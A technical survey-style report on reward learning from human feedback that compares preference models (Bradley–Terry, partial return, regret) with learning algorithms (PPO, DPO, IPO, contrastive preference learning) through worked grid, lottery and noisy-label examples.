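# Preference models and learning algorithms in reward learning from human feedback: which choice matters more

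## What the two choices are, and what "matters more" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains machine-learning systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of behaviours and mark the one they prefer. A program uses those marks to estimate a reward function, which gives a number to each step or response, higher when it is more wanted. Training then changes the system so that its behaviour scores well under that estimate. The method began with control problems and became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on text, and as the dominant method for style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

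Learning a reward function from human feedback requires choosing a preference model and a learning algorithm. A preference model is an assumed formula for the probability that a person prefers one option to another, given that person's reward function. A learning algorithm either fits a reward function to the feedback and then optimises for it, or fits a policy (a rule for choosing actions or responses) to the feedback directly. The claim at issue is that the preference model affects the outcome more than the algorithm does. This can mean at least three things, and whether it is true depends a good deal on which one is meant.

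### From one comparison to a trained policy

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with an example in which an agent has to reach a goal square on a small grid, and every move earns a reward of −1. A person watches two short recordings of the agent's behaviour, called segments, each two moves long. In the left-hand segment both moves take the agent further from the goal, and in the right-hand one both bring it closer. They suspect that most readers will prefer the right-hand segment.

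Say the person does. The program stores the pair with a label, μ = (0, 1). The opposite choice would give (1, 0), and a tie (0.5, 0.5). The label is all the information that passes from the person to the program; the −1 per step stays hidden. To get from labels back to a reward function, the program needs a way to compute how probable each label would be if the person had this or that reward function. It can then look for the reward function that makes the whole set of labels most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

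$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, r̂ is a candidate reward function, and P is the probability that someone with that reward function would choose one segment over the other. The person's actual choice adds almost nothing to the loss if it was nearly certain under r̂, and 0.69 if its probability was one half.

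The last step is to compute a policy. The grid is small enough for Knox and colleagues to run value iteration, a standard method that computes the best achievable total reward from every square, and use the results to find the best moves under r̂. They then score those moves by the ground-truth reward function, the one the person actually has. Experimenters know this function only in simulations or when they have taught it to their subjects beforehand.

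In this chain, the learning algorithm covers the form of r̂ (a table, a weighted sum or a neural network), the optimiser and the search for a policy. The preference model supplies only the formula for P, but the loss is undefined without it.

### What the probability depends on

Nearly all work in the field fills the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference of their scores:

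$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{f(A)}}{e^{f(A)} + e^{f(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(A) - f(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A person who chooses like this is called "Boltzmann-rational". They choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they pick better options more often but sometimes make mistakes, mostly between options that are close in value. Economists and psychologists call the same formula the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The formula doesn't specify what the score f of a segment is, and the two best-known preference models for segments define it differently.

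Under the partial-return model, f is the sum of the rewards within the segment. Under the regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed, f is minus the segment's regret, meaning how far the segment falls short of the best possible decisions, summed over its steps:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

V\*(s) is the best total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the best total it can expect from s if it first takes action a. The difference, V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), is how much expected reward the agent loses by taking a instead of the best action. When nothing in the task is random, the sum of these differences over a segment equals the value of the starting state, minus the rewards collected on the way, minus the value of the state where the segment ends.

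In the grid example, both segments have a partial return of −2, because each contains two moves at −1, but their regrets differ. If both segments start five squares from the goal, the starting value is −5. The left-hand segment ends seven squares away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The right-hand segment ends three squares away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The partial-return model therefore predicts an even split between the two segments, while the regret model predicts that about 98% of choices go to the right-hand one.

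Now let 98 people in 100 really choose the right-hand segment. A program that uses the regret model can leave the reward at −1 per step, since this already predicts what happened. A program that uses the partial-return model cannot, because equal sums predict a tie. It has to find rewards that put the two sums about 4 apart, for instance −2 for each move away from the goal and 0 for each move towards it. The labels and the loss are identical in both cases, and the fitted rewards are different. (An agent that maximises the second reward would still walk straight to the goal, so here the error in the reward does not show up in the behaviour. It is not safe to count on that in general.)

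The two models also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. The regret formula rates it as poor because Q\* averages over all possible draws. However, the regret model makes the extra assumption that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues concede that this will hold less well where the person has little expertise.

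The partial return and regret models give the same probabilities when nothing is random and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends there. The choice between the two models therefore makes no difference for single-turn comparisons of language-model responses, though it does matter in conversations of several turns. Anyone who wants a different preference model for single-turn comparisons has to change something else, such as the assumption that all annotators share one reward function.

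### What PPO and DPO do

For a language model, the options are responses y to a prompt x, and the Bradley–Terry score of a response is its reward r(x, y). Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and training it on labelled pairs with the cross-entropy loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, this training is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. They add that the data can determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

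The second half of the pipeline then looks for a policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where r_φ is the reward model and π_ref is the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Without such a price the policy tends to drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

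PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy on its own outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, with no human feedback in sight. It works in rounds. The current policy produces a batch of behaviour, the algorithm estimates for each action how much better or worse it turned out than expected (the advantage, Â), and several passes of gradient ascent then make the better actions more likely. Several passes over one batch can push the policy too far, so PPO maximises a clipped objective:

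$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the batch, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once the ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further does not raise the objective any more. In RLHF, the reward used to compute Â is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. Assumptions about people affect PPO only through that score, so a developer can replace PPO without changing them. The replacement could be REINFORCE, an older method, or one of the newer variants that Lambert covers, such as GRPO. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that PPO was meant to improve on REINFORCE's noisier gradient estimates.

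DPO, direct preference optimization, fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same KL-penalised objective and use a known fact about it: for any reward function, the best policy equals π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a normalising factor. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy, r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so that last term cancels, and what is left is a loss on the policy itself:

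$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here h(x, y) stands for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the part of the reward that does not cancel. The annotator chose response y_w and rejected y_l, and σ is the logistic function. Minimising the loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

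Liu and colleagues describe DPO as maximum-likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward written in terms of the policy. PPO-based RLHF and DPO therefore share a preference model, and if that model holds, their ideal solutions coincide. Comparing them is thus a comparison of algorithms. In practice their results can differ considerably, if only because DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs while PPO keeps generating new responses.

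### Where the line between the choices blurs

The division so far puts the formula for P in the preference model and everything else in the learning algorithm. Many papers don't keep the two separate, and the first difficulty is the loss. A change to the loss can change the assumed model of the human or only the method of estimation, and readers can't tell which from the code.

Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 work popularised the partial-return approach, assumed that a person picks at random 10% of the time. This is an assumption about people, though it could be mistaken for a training trick because in code it is a one-line adjustment that keeps the loss from exploding on odd labels. It differs from the plain Bradley–Terry model, in which errors become vanishingly rare as the options grow further apart.

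A harder case is IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort alignment methods by preference model, regularisation and type of data, and they list the preference model as "Bradley–Terry" for DPO and "squared margin" for IPO. But a squared margin is a loss, and on its face it contains no formula for how people choose. DPO minimises −log σ(z) and IPO minimises (z − 1)², where σ is the logistic function and z is the margin between the two responses. Suppose annotators choose A over B with frequency p, and the policy is free to set the margin for this pair. The average loss is then lowest at z = log(p/(1 − p)) for DPO and z = 2p − 1 for IPO. At p = 0.98 these margins are 3.9 and 0.96. At p = 1 DPO's margin grows without limit, while IPO's is 1.

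Raheja and Pochhi introduce IPO as a better estimator that guards against overfitting when annotators all agree. It can equally be described as assuming a different human, whose choice frequencies rise linearly with the margin instead of along a logistic curve. Both descriptions are correct. A workable rule is to consider what result the procedure would reach with unlimited labels on a single pair. A change belongs to the preference model if it alters the score difference inferred when one option is chosen 98 times in 100. It belongs to the algorithm if it alters only how fast or how reliably the procedure reaches that result, as the learning rate and PPO's clipping do. By this rule, IPO changes the preference model, so Raheja and Pochhi put it in the correct column.

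The rule does not help when one decision changes both the preference model and the learning algorithm. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) replaces partial return with regret in the preference model, and this leads to a new algorithm. The paper uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. In this setting, the negated regret of an action equals α log π\*(a|s), a constant times the log-probability that the optimal policy gives to that action. Substituting this into the regret formula eliminates the reward and leaves a supervised loss on the policy, as in DPO. DPO is the special case in which segments are one step long and share a starting state.

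On simulated robot-arm tasks, with one comparison label per segment and labels computed from regret, Hejna and colleagues' method beat the earlier methods in five of six environments. One of those earlier methods, P-IQL, fits a reward under the partial-return model and then runs offline reinforcement learning on it. The two methods differ in both preference model and algorithm, so the result does not show which difference caused the improvement. There is some reason to credit the algorithm, because Hejna and colleagues prove that the function P-IQL aims to learn from regret-based labels preserves the optimal policy, and they expect such labels to help P-IQL.

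Later papers have chosen the method for different reasons. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) cites the criticism that rewards alone fail to capture human preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accepts that the partial-return approach would lead to an equivalent optimal policy, but prefers the regret-based method because it avoids reinforcement learning, so the convenience of the algorithm decided the preference model.

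The assumed human can also change while the computation stays the same. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) writes both preference models as one formula, in which a segment's score is the sum of some function g over its steps. The same code fits g under both models, but g is the reward if people judge by partial return and the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, if they judge by regret. In the grid example, the optimal advantage gives the −2 and 0 above. A reward needs a further search for a policy, whereas with an optimal advantage the agent can just take the highest-scoring action in each state. Knox and colleagues show that standard ChatGPT-style training of language models can be interpreted either way.

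### Where the claim comes from

The usual starting point for the claim is the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, which concludes that the choice of preference model "is impactful". This conclusion is well founded, supported by proofs about what each model's preferences can reveal and by data from human subjects, but it does not compare the effect of preference models with that of algorithms. Knox and colleagues report that all the main algorithms in the paper minimise the same cross-entropy loss and differ only in how they calculate the preference probabilities. Keeping the loss the same is good experimental practice because it isolates the effect of the preference model, but it also means the experiments cannot show how much a different learning algorithm would have affected the results.

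Even this swap did not perfectly isolate the effect of the preference model. Computing exact regret requires solving the whole task again for every candidate reward, which is too slow inside a fitting loop, so Knox and colleagues approximated it in their experiments from the behaviour of a set of policies prepared in advance. Partial return needs no such approximation. To conclude that the choice of preference model is "more impactful" than the choice of learning algorithm, and not just "impactful", a reader needs evidence about the algorithm's effect from another source.

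Others rank the choices differently. Raheja and Pochhi write that the preference model "fundamentally shapes what can be learned", but they call the choice between training on fresh outputs and training on a fixed dataset "perhaps the most consequential design choice". This report treats that choice as part of the algorithm and its data. Neither claim is based on an experiment that measured both factors.

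### Three readings of "matters more"

Let the score of a system be how well its final policy does by the ground-truth reward.

One reading of "matters more" compares *spread*. A researcher fixes the algorithm, tries every preference model that people actually use, and records the gap between the best and worst scores, then fixes the preference model and does the same with the algorithms. The choice that produces the wider gap matters more. This reading is the easiest to test, and a practitioner choosing among published methods will care about it most. Its weakness is that the result depends on which methods are compared.

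How much the choice of algorithm seems to matter depends on which options are counted, as Schulman and colleagues' own tests show. They ran variants of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The variants with some form of clipping or penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.82, while the variant with neither averaged −0.39. The spread due to the algorithm is 1.21 if that last variant counts as an option in use, and 0.20 if it does not. Similarly, including a sufficiently poor preference model can make the choice of preference model look as important as one likes.

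In the *headroom* sense, the part of a particular system that matters more is the one that would raise the score more if it alone were made perfect. A perfect preference model is the formula by which people really choose, and a perfect algorithm finds the exact optimum of whatever objective it receives. This sense is useful to someone deciding where to spend the next year of work. Outside a simulation, nobody has the true formula, so the gain is hard to measure directly.

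Improving the optimiser can also make the policy worse. Liu and colleagues warn that when the reward model is misspecified, meaning it does not match the process that produced the data, a policy may exploit the model's weaknesses, and a stronger optimiser would do this more thoroughly. How much can be gained by improving one part therefore depends on the other.

"Matters more" can mean causing more of the error that would remain with unlimited labels. Errors from small samples would vanish, while those from a wrong formula for P would remain. Some algorithmic errors would remain too, so this reading does not make the preference model matter more by definition. A policy network may be too limited to represent the best behaviour, and labels on one narrow kind of response, however many, carry little information about the others.

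Which choice matters more also depends on whether one measures error in the learned reward function or in the policy trained on it. In the grid example, the partial-return program ends up with a wrong reward function no matter how many labels it gets, but it still finds a good route to the goal. The wrong reward may not matter to a developer who will use it only once, to train one policy for one task, but it should worry someone who plans to reuse it in a new environment.

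These readings can disagree about a single system. Suppose, using invented figures with 100 as the best possible score, that a system with a partial-return model and a given algorithm scores 70. Switching to the regret model raises the score to 74, and switching to the rival algorithm raises it to 84, so the algorithm matters more on spread. Suppose also that the true formula for people's choices would raise the original score to 90, and a perfect algorithm would raise it only to 86. The preference model then matters more on headroom. If the original algorithm's only fault is that it needs a lot of data, unlimited labels would also raise the score to 86, and the 14 points still missing would all come from the preference model. Spread and headroom disagree here because the two preference models on offer are close to each other but far from how people actually choose.

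## What unlimited data would reveal under each preference model

With unlimited labels, a program's errors can no longer come from small samples, but the labels may still lack information the program needs. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues propose a test for this. It assumes that people follow some preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. The preference model is identifiable if every reward function that fits their labels as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the ground-truth reward. The fitted reward can differ from the true one, since doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the optimal policies.

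A better algorithm cannot fix a preference model that fails this test. If two reward functions would lead people to give exactly the same labels but call for different actions, an algorithm that works from the labels alone must treat both cases alike, so it learns the wrong policy in at least one of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies the related problem of inferring a reward function from what people do. Because it analyses models of behaviour rather than algorithms, its results hold for any algorithm that relies on one of those models.

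An algorithm that favors simple reward functions may still pick the right candidate if the true one happens to be simple. But favoring simple functions is a further assumption about what people want, and more labels of the same kind cannot test it.

The test concerns how people judge, which a developer can't control by choosing a formula. If people gave their labels by adding up rewards, writing the regret formula into the loss adds no information to those labels. Knox and colleagues therefore call this part of their work normative. They ask which way of judging a developer should want people to use.

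### Why regret passes

Under the regret model, a reward function that minimises the loss on unlimited labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A segment's regret is zero if every action in it is optimal, and positive otherwise. The fitted reward must reproduce the choice probability for every pair of segments. These probabilities rank the segments by regret, since the segment with less regret is preferred more than half the time. The top-ranked segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, because a segment can start with that action and continue optimally. The ranking therefore determines which actions are optimal in each state. Since the fitted reward produces the same ranking as the true reward, it has the same optimal policies.

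The proof requires only that people choose the lower-regret segment more than half the time and choose equally often between segments with equal regret. It therefore doesn't depend on the logistic curve, and it also covers people who never make a mistake.

The theorem is less surprising given the regret model's assumption that people can recognise a good decision. Under that assumption, the person has already worked out the solution, so the labels contain it. Someone who judges by partial return only has to add up rewards, and the machine can do the planning.

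### The lottery

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return fails the test in three situations, including when people never make mistakes. Their example has a single decision between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives a reward of *r* or −10 with equal chance, and then the task ends. The risky action is worth taking only if *r* is more than 10.

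| | *r* = 11 | *r* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best action | risky | safe |
| Ranking by partial return | win, safe, lose | win, safe, lose |
| Ranking by regret | win and lose tied, then safe | safe, then win and lose tied |

A person who judges by partial return without error prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whatever *r* is. The labels are therefore the same in both columns, even though the best action differs. If the person judges by regret, the labels differ, because whether a risky choice counts as good or bad doesn't depend on the outcome of the draw.

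Regret helps here because it measures the quality of decisions, and looking ahead alone would not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from a model they call change in expected return, which adds the rewards in the segment to the value of its end state and subtracts the value of its start state. When outcomes involve no chance, this equals negated regret. In the lottery, however, it ranks winning above safety and safety above losing for either value of *r*, so it fails as partial return does.

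Mistakes can solve this problem because their frequency depends on how far apart the options are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noiseless comparisons contain only ordinal information (the order of the options), while Boltzmann-rational comparisons also contain cardinal information (the distances between them). In the lottery, the risky action is best exactly when people choose winning over safety more reliably than they choose safety over losing. If *r* is 11, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people mistakenly choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 choices. If *r* is 9, it predicts about once in 8,100. In both cases, it predicts that they choose losing over safety about once in 22,000. A program would need a huge number of repeated comparisons to tell these rates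 apart, but it would need fewer if people made more mistakes. If every reward were a tenth as large, people would choose winning over safety 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, and they would choose safety over losing 73% of the time in both.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and how much a small error in the assumed form matters is a separate question. A more robust fix is to ask directly whether the person would take an even chance of *r* or −10 over a certain 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between whole distributions of outcomes determine the reward closely enough to find the optimal policies.

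The failure can also occur without chance, as a counterexample from Knox and colleagues shows. To illustrate it with suitable numbers, suppose an agent can leave a task at once with a penalty of 10 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a penalty of 4 and worse if each has a penalty of 6. In both cases, a person who compares single steps without error prefers a detour step to the exit.

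The lottery also shows a limitation of regret. Rewards of 11 and −10 average 0.5, and so do rewards of 2 and −1. Regret depends only on the average, so regret labels cannot distinguish the two pairs. At even odds this does no harm, since the risky action is best under both. But if a developer reuses the learned reward where a win comes up only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −1.6 under the first pair and 0.2 under the second, so the best action differs. Noisy partial-return labels would distinguish the two pairs. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that data which depend on the reward only through a Q-function, as regret does, give no guarantee once the odds change. The identifiability theorem for regret holds only for one environment at a time.

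### The same gap in language models

In a language model, the variety of prompts plays the same role as the coin toss. A change to the network that improves some answers can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell. Training makes trade-offs between prompts, but comparison labels do not indicate how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another.

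Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, an improvement they value at 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two, so it wins two to one on comparison labels. They prove that no algorithm restricted to ordinal comparisons can always select the available model that the developer would most prefer. The theorem assumes a single, consistent set of preferences, so it does not depend on disagreement among annotators.

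*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a collection of skills, and further training as learning which skill to use on which query. It assumes that there are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart. Even with unlimited, noiseless preference labels on fresh outputs, every algorithm then has some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst case, and the shortfall may be much smaller for an ordinary goal. Zhao and colleagues identify checking and revising one's reasoning as a behavior that preference training could plausibly discourage. It helps on hard problems but looks like padding on easy ones, so it can lose most single comparisons and still be the best general habit. In their test,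 Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for an annotator on 50 questions, each with two correct answers, and usually preferred the answer without backtracking.

Noise in people's choices is a doubtful remedy here. Whitfill and Slocum observe that people would almost always choose the better answer, whether the worse one has an obvious spelling mistake or gives dangerous medical advice. The frequency of a choice then reflects how easy the difference is to see, not how much it matters. Zhao and colleagues add that noise helps only if the developer knows its form. Suppose the odds of choosing one answer over another equal the ratio of their values, instead of depending on the difference. The impossibility result then returns, because answers worth 0.2 and 0.1 give the same two-to-one odds as answers worth 0.8 and 0.4, although four times as much is at stake in the second pair.

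Replacing partial return with regret does not help either, because the two are the same for single answers. Both papers recommend collecting data other than comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, on more than 25,000 pairs, and the annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that a small number of numerical ratings keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. The number of ratings needed grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of options.

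### Tasks that can end early or late

The second failure of partial return appears in tasks whose episodes vary in length, and noise in the labels doesn't fix it. In the grid task from the previous section, every move earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each move earn +1. When two two-move segments are compared, both totals change from −2 to +2, so the difference between them is still zero. In general, adding a constant *c* to each reward adds *c* times the segment's length to its total. When the segments have equal length, these additions cancel and every choice probability stays the same.

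The best behaviour changes with the constant added to the reward for each move. At −1 per move, the agent should take the shortest route to the goal. At +1 per move, it should never arrive, since each further move adds reward and arriving ends the accumulation. The labels fit "reach the goal" and "avoid the goal" equally well, so which one the agent learns depends on the constant the optimiser happens to settle on.

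Regret labels change as they should, because the added constant changes which moves are optimal. Partial return can be fixed in several ways. Developers often force all episodes to the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this failure is part of the reason. Developers can also treat the episode as continuing after the goal with zero reward on every step. A two-move segment that reaches the goal on its first move then totals −1 under the original rewards, which beats −2, and +1 under the shifted rewards, which loses to +2. Comparing segments of different lengths, which Skalse and colleagues allow in their analysis, has a similar effect. Each fix either adds a fact or a kind of comparison that the original labels lacked, or removes the tasks in which the constant matters.

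Knox and colleagues found that partial return did catastrophically badly in their grid experiments without such a patch. So a practitioner may well run into this failure by accident, unlike the one in the lottery.

### One-step segments and the discount factor

The remaining failure concerns the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. Suppose an agent can either take 1 now and stop, or take 0 now and receive 3 on the next step. Waiting is worth 2.7 if γ = 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.6 if γ = 0.2, which makes it the worse one.

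If each segment is a single step, its partial return is the immediate reward, so people would give the same labels whatever their discount factor γ. Regret includes the value of what comes later, so the labels differ with γ. Stopping has a regret of 1.7 at γ = 0.9, while waiting has a regret of 0.4 at γ = 0.2. This is the mildest of the three failures because a developer who knows the discount factor can supply it, although having to guess it means choosing part of the policy without evidence.

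### When people follow regret and the program assumes partial return

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues find that assuming partial return often does little harm when people in fact judge by regret, although these theorems might suggest that it would make a program fail badly.

The program then mistakes the optimal advantage (in the grid, 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away) for a reward, and searches for the policy with the highest total. If the fit is perfect, it still finds the right policy. In every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and the agent reaches 0 by taking the best action each time. Maximising the total is therefore equivalent to taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The discount factor doesn't affect the choice either,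 because the best possible future total is always 0.

The mistaken reward is even easier to learn from than the true one, because each action's immediate score already includes its long-term consequences. In Knox and colleagues' experiments on 100 simulated grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated labels than from the ground-truth reward.

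Problems arise when the fit is imperfect and the best score in some states is not 0. The labels again do not determine the constant added to every score. Suppose the program learns 1.5 for a move towards the goal and −0.5 for a move away, which is the correct advantage plus 1.5. The greedy agent still walks to the goal, since 1.5 is the higher score in every state. An agent that maximises the total score never finishes, because it can step forwards and back forever and gain 1 on each round trip.

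Knox and colleagues predicted from this that the effect of further optimisation would depend on the loop (a path that returns to its starting state) with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, the optimised agent never ends the episode, and if all loops have negative totals, it always does. Further optimisation should therefore hurt when this bias is wrong for the task and help when it is right. They compared greedy action with further optimisation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, varying the number of labels, the segment length and whether the labels were noisy. The two did equally well in 1,005 runs. The prediction held in 73 of the other 75, and both agents were near-optimal in the remaining two. However, the grids had at most ten squares, so the share of harmless runs is weak evidence about larger tasks.

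The patch from the grid task, which adds steps with zero reward after the end of the episode to the training data, also helps here. It moved the best score in each state closer to 0, and further optimisation did much better. Greedy action already did well without it. A developer could also subtract the best score in each state by hand, which removed every difference between the two approaches in the 90 grids. Knox and colleagues advise against this subtraction because it can change the optimal policies if people actually judge by partial return.

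A wrong preference model left the policy intact in most runs, and where it did damage, the damage came from the extra optimisation the program ran on the fitted function. The preference model is responsible for this as well as the algorithm, because a program that assumed regret would have no reason to run that optimisation. Knox and colleagues warn that their result doesn't justify trusting partial return, since the arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode appears frequently even with the patch.

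The argument also assumes that people judge each action by the best outcome that could follow it. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that this ignores who is acting. An annotator may mark down a position that would be excellent for an expert because they expect the clumsy agent in the recording to carry on. Labels on recordings of several agents can then contradict each other, and a program that assumes optimal play throughout will attribute the contradictions to chance in the environment. They propose storing each segment with the policy that produced it, which is again a change to the data.

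### What this means for one-step language models

Most preference training of language models uses segments of one step, each consisting of a prompt and a single response. Knox and colleagues point out that the training behind ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 scores each response on its own, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. This is hard to justify for a chatbot if the scores are rewards, because rewards in a conversation ought to add up over its turns. If the scores are optimal advantages, no justification is needed, because the highest-scoring response is the right one whatever the discount factor. PPO is then only a way to find high-scoring responses among a vast number of possible ones.

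The added constant is also harmless, because every episode consists of one response, so raising all scores by 5 favours none of them. Of the three failures, only the ordinal one can still affect the policy in this setting, by changing the trade-offs it makes between prompts.

The other problems return in longer interactions. If a developer trains a reward model on single responses and then maximises its total over a conversation, this would favour long conversations if typical scores are positive and short ones if they are negative. The preference labels do not determine which sign the scores have. Learning a reward under the regret model would avoid this, but the known method has to re-approximate the optimal advantage as the candidate reward changes during training, which is difficult at the scale of a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, developers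 have not yet widely adopted preferences over multi-turn interactions.

The difficulty can also arise inside a single answer, if annotators compare unfinished chains of reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal differ by a term that depends on the point the reasoning has reached. This term cancels for two complete answers to the same prompt, as in DPO, but generally not for partial solutions, so a program that assumes partial return has to estimate the term or fix it by convention. Regret does not depend on the term, because it is the same for all of these reward functions.

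## How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

The identifiability results assume that people follow some preference model exactly. Real people don't, so a developer needs to know how much error a slightly wrong model causes in the learned reward. If small errors in the preference model caused only small errors in the reward, the model would be one source of error among several, and developers could improve it gradually. If small errors in the model could cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, no improvement in the learning algorithm would make up for a model that is only approximately right. Researchers have proved theorems supporting each possibility, under different assumptions.

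### A tenth of the labels flipped

Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 4, and people compare only the worst with the middle one and the middle one with the best. They choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, but 10% of the labels are then reversed, perhaps because someone pressed the wrong key. Without the reversals, the middle outcome would beat the worst 73.1% of the time, and the best would beat the middle one 95.3% of the time. The reversals lower these figures to 68.5% and 86.2%.

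A program that ignores the flips converts each frequency p into a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)). This gives 0.78 for the first gap and 1.83 for the second, so the inferred rewards are 0, 0.78 and 2.61. The flips shrink the small gap by 22% and the large one by 39%, because they distort near-certain choices more than doubtful ones. This uneven shrinkage can change which policies are best, whereas shrinking both gaps in the same proportion would not.

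Now let the agent choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 27% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The gamble is truly worth 1.08, which beats 1. Under the fitted rewards it is worth 0.70, which loses to 0.78, so the agent turns it down. More labels only bring the estimates closer to 0.78 and 2.61, and a better optimiser makes the agent turn the gamble down more reliably. The repair is to put the flips into the formula:

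$$P(A \succ B) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. With unlimited labels, a program that uses this formula recovers 0, 1 and 4.

A developer may know that some labels are wrong without knowing how many. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people pick at random 10% of the time amounts to a flip rate of 5%, because half of the random picks agree with the considered choice anyway. Here that would go only part of the way:

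| Flip rate the program assumes | Fitted reward, middle | Fitted reward, best | Chance of the best outcome above which the agent gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 2.61 | 29.8% |
| 5% | 0.87 | 3.10 | 28.2% |
| 8% | 0.94 | 3.55 | 26.6% |
| 10% (correct) | 1 | 4 | 25% |

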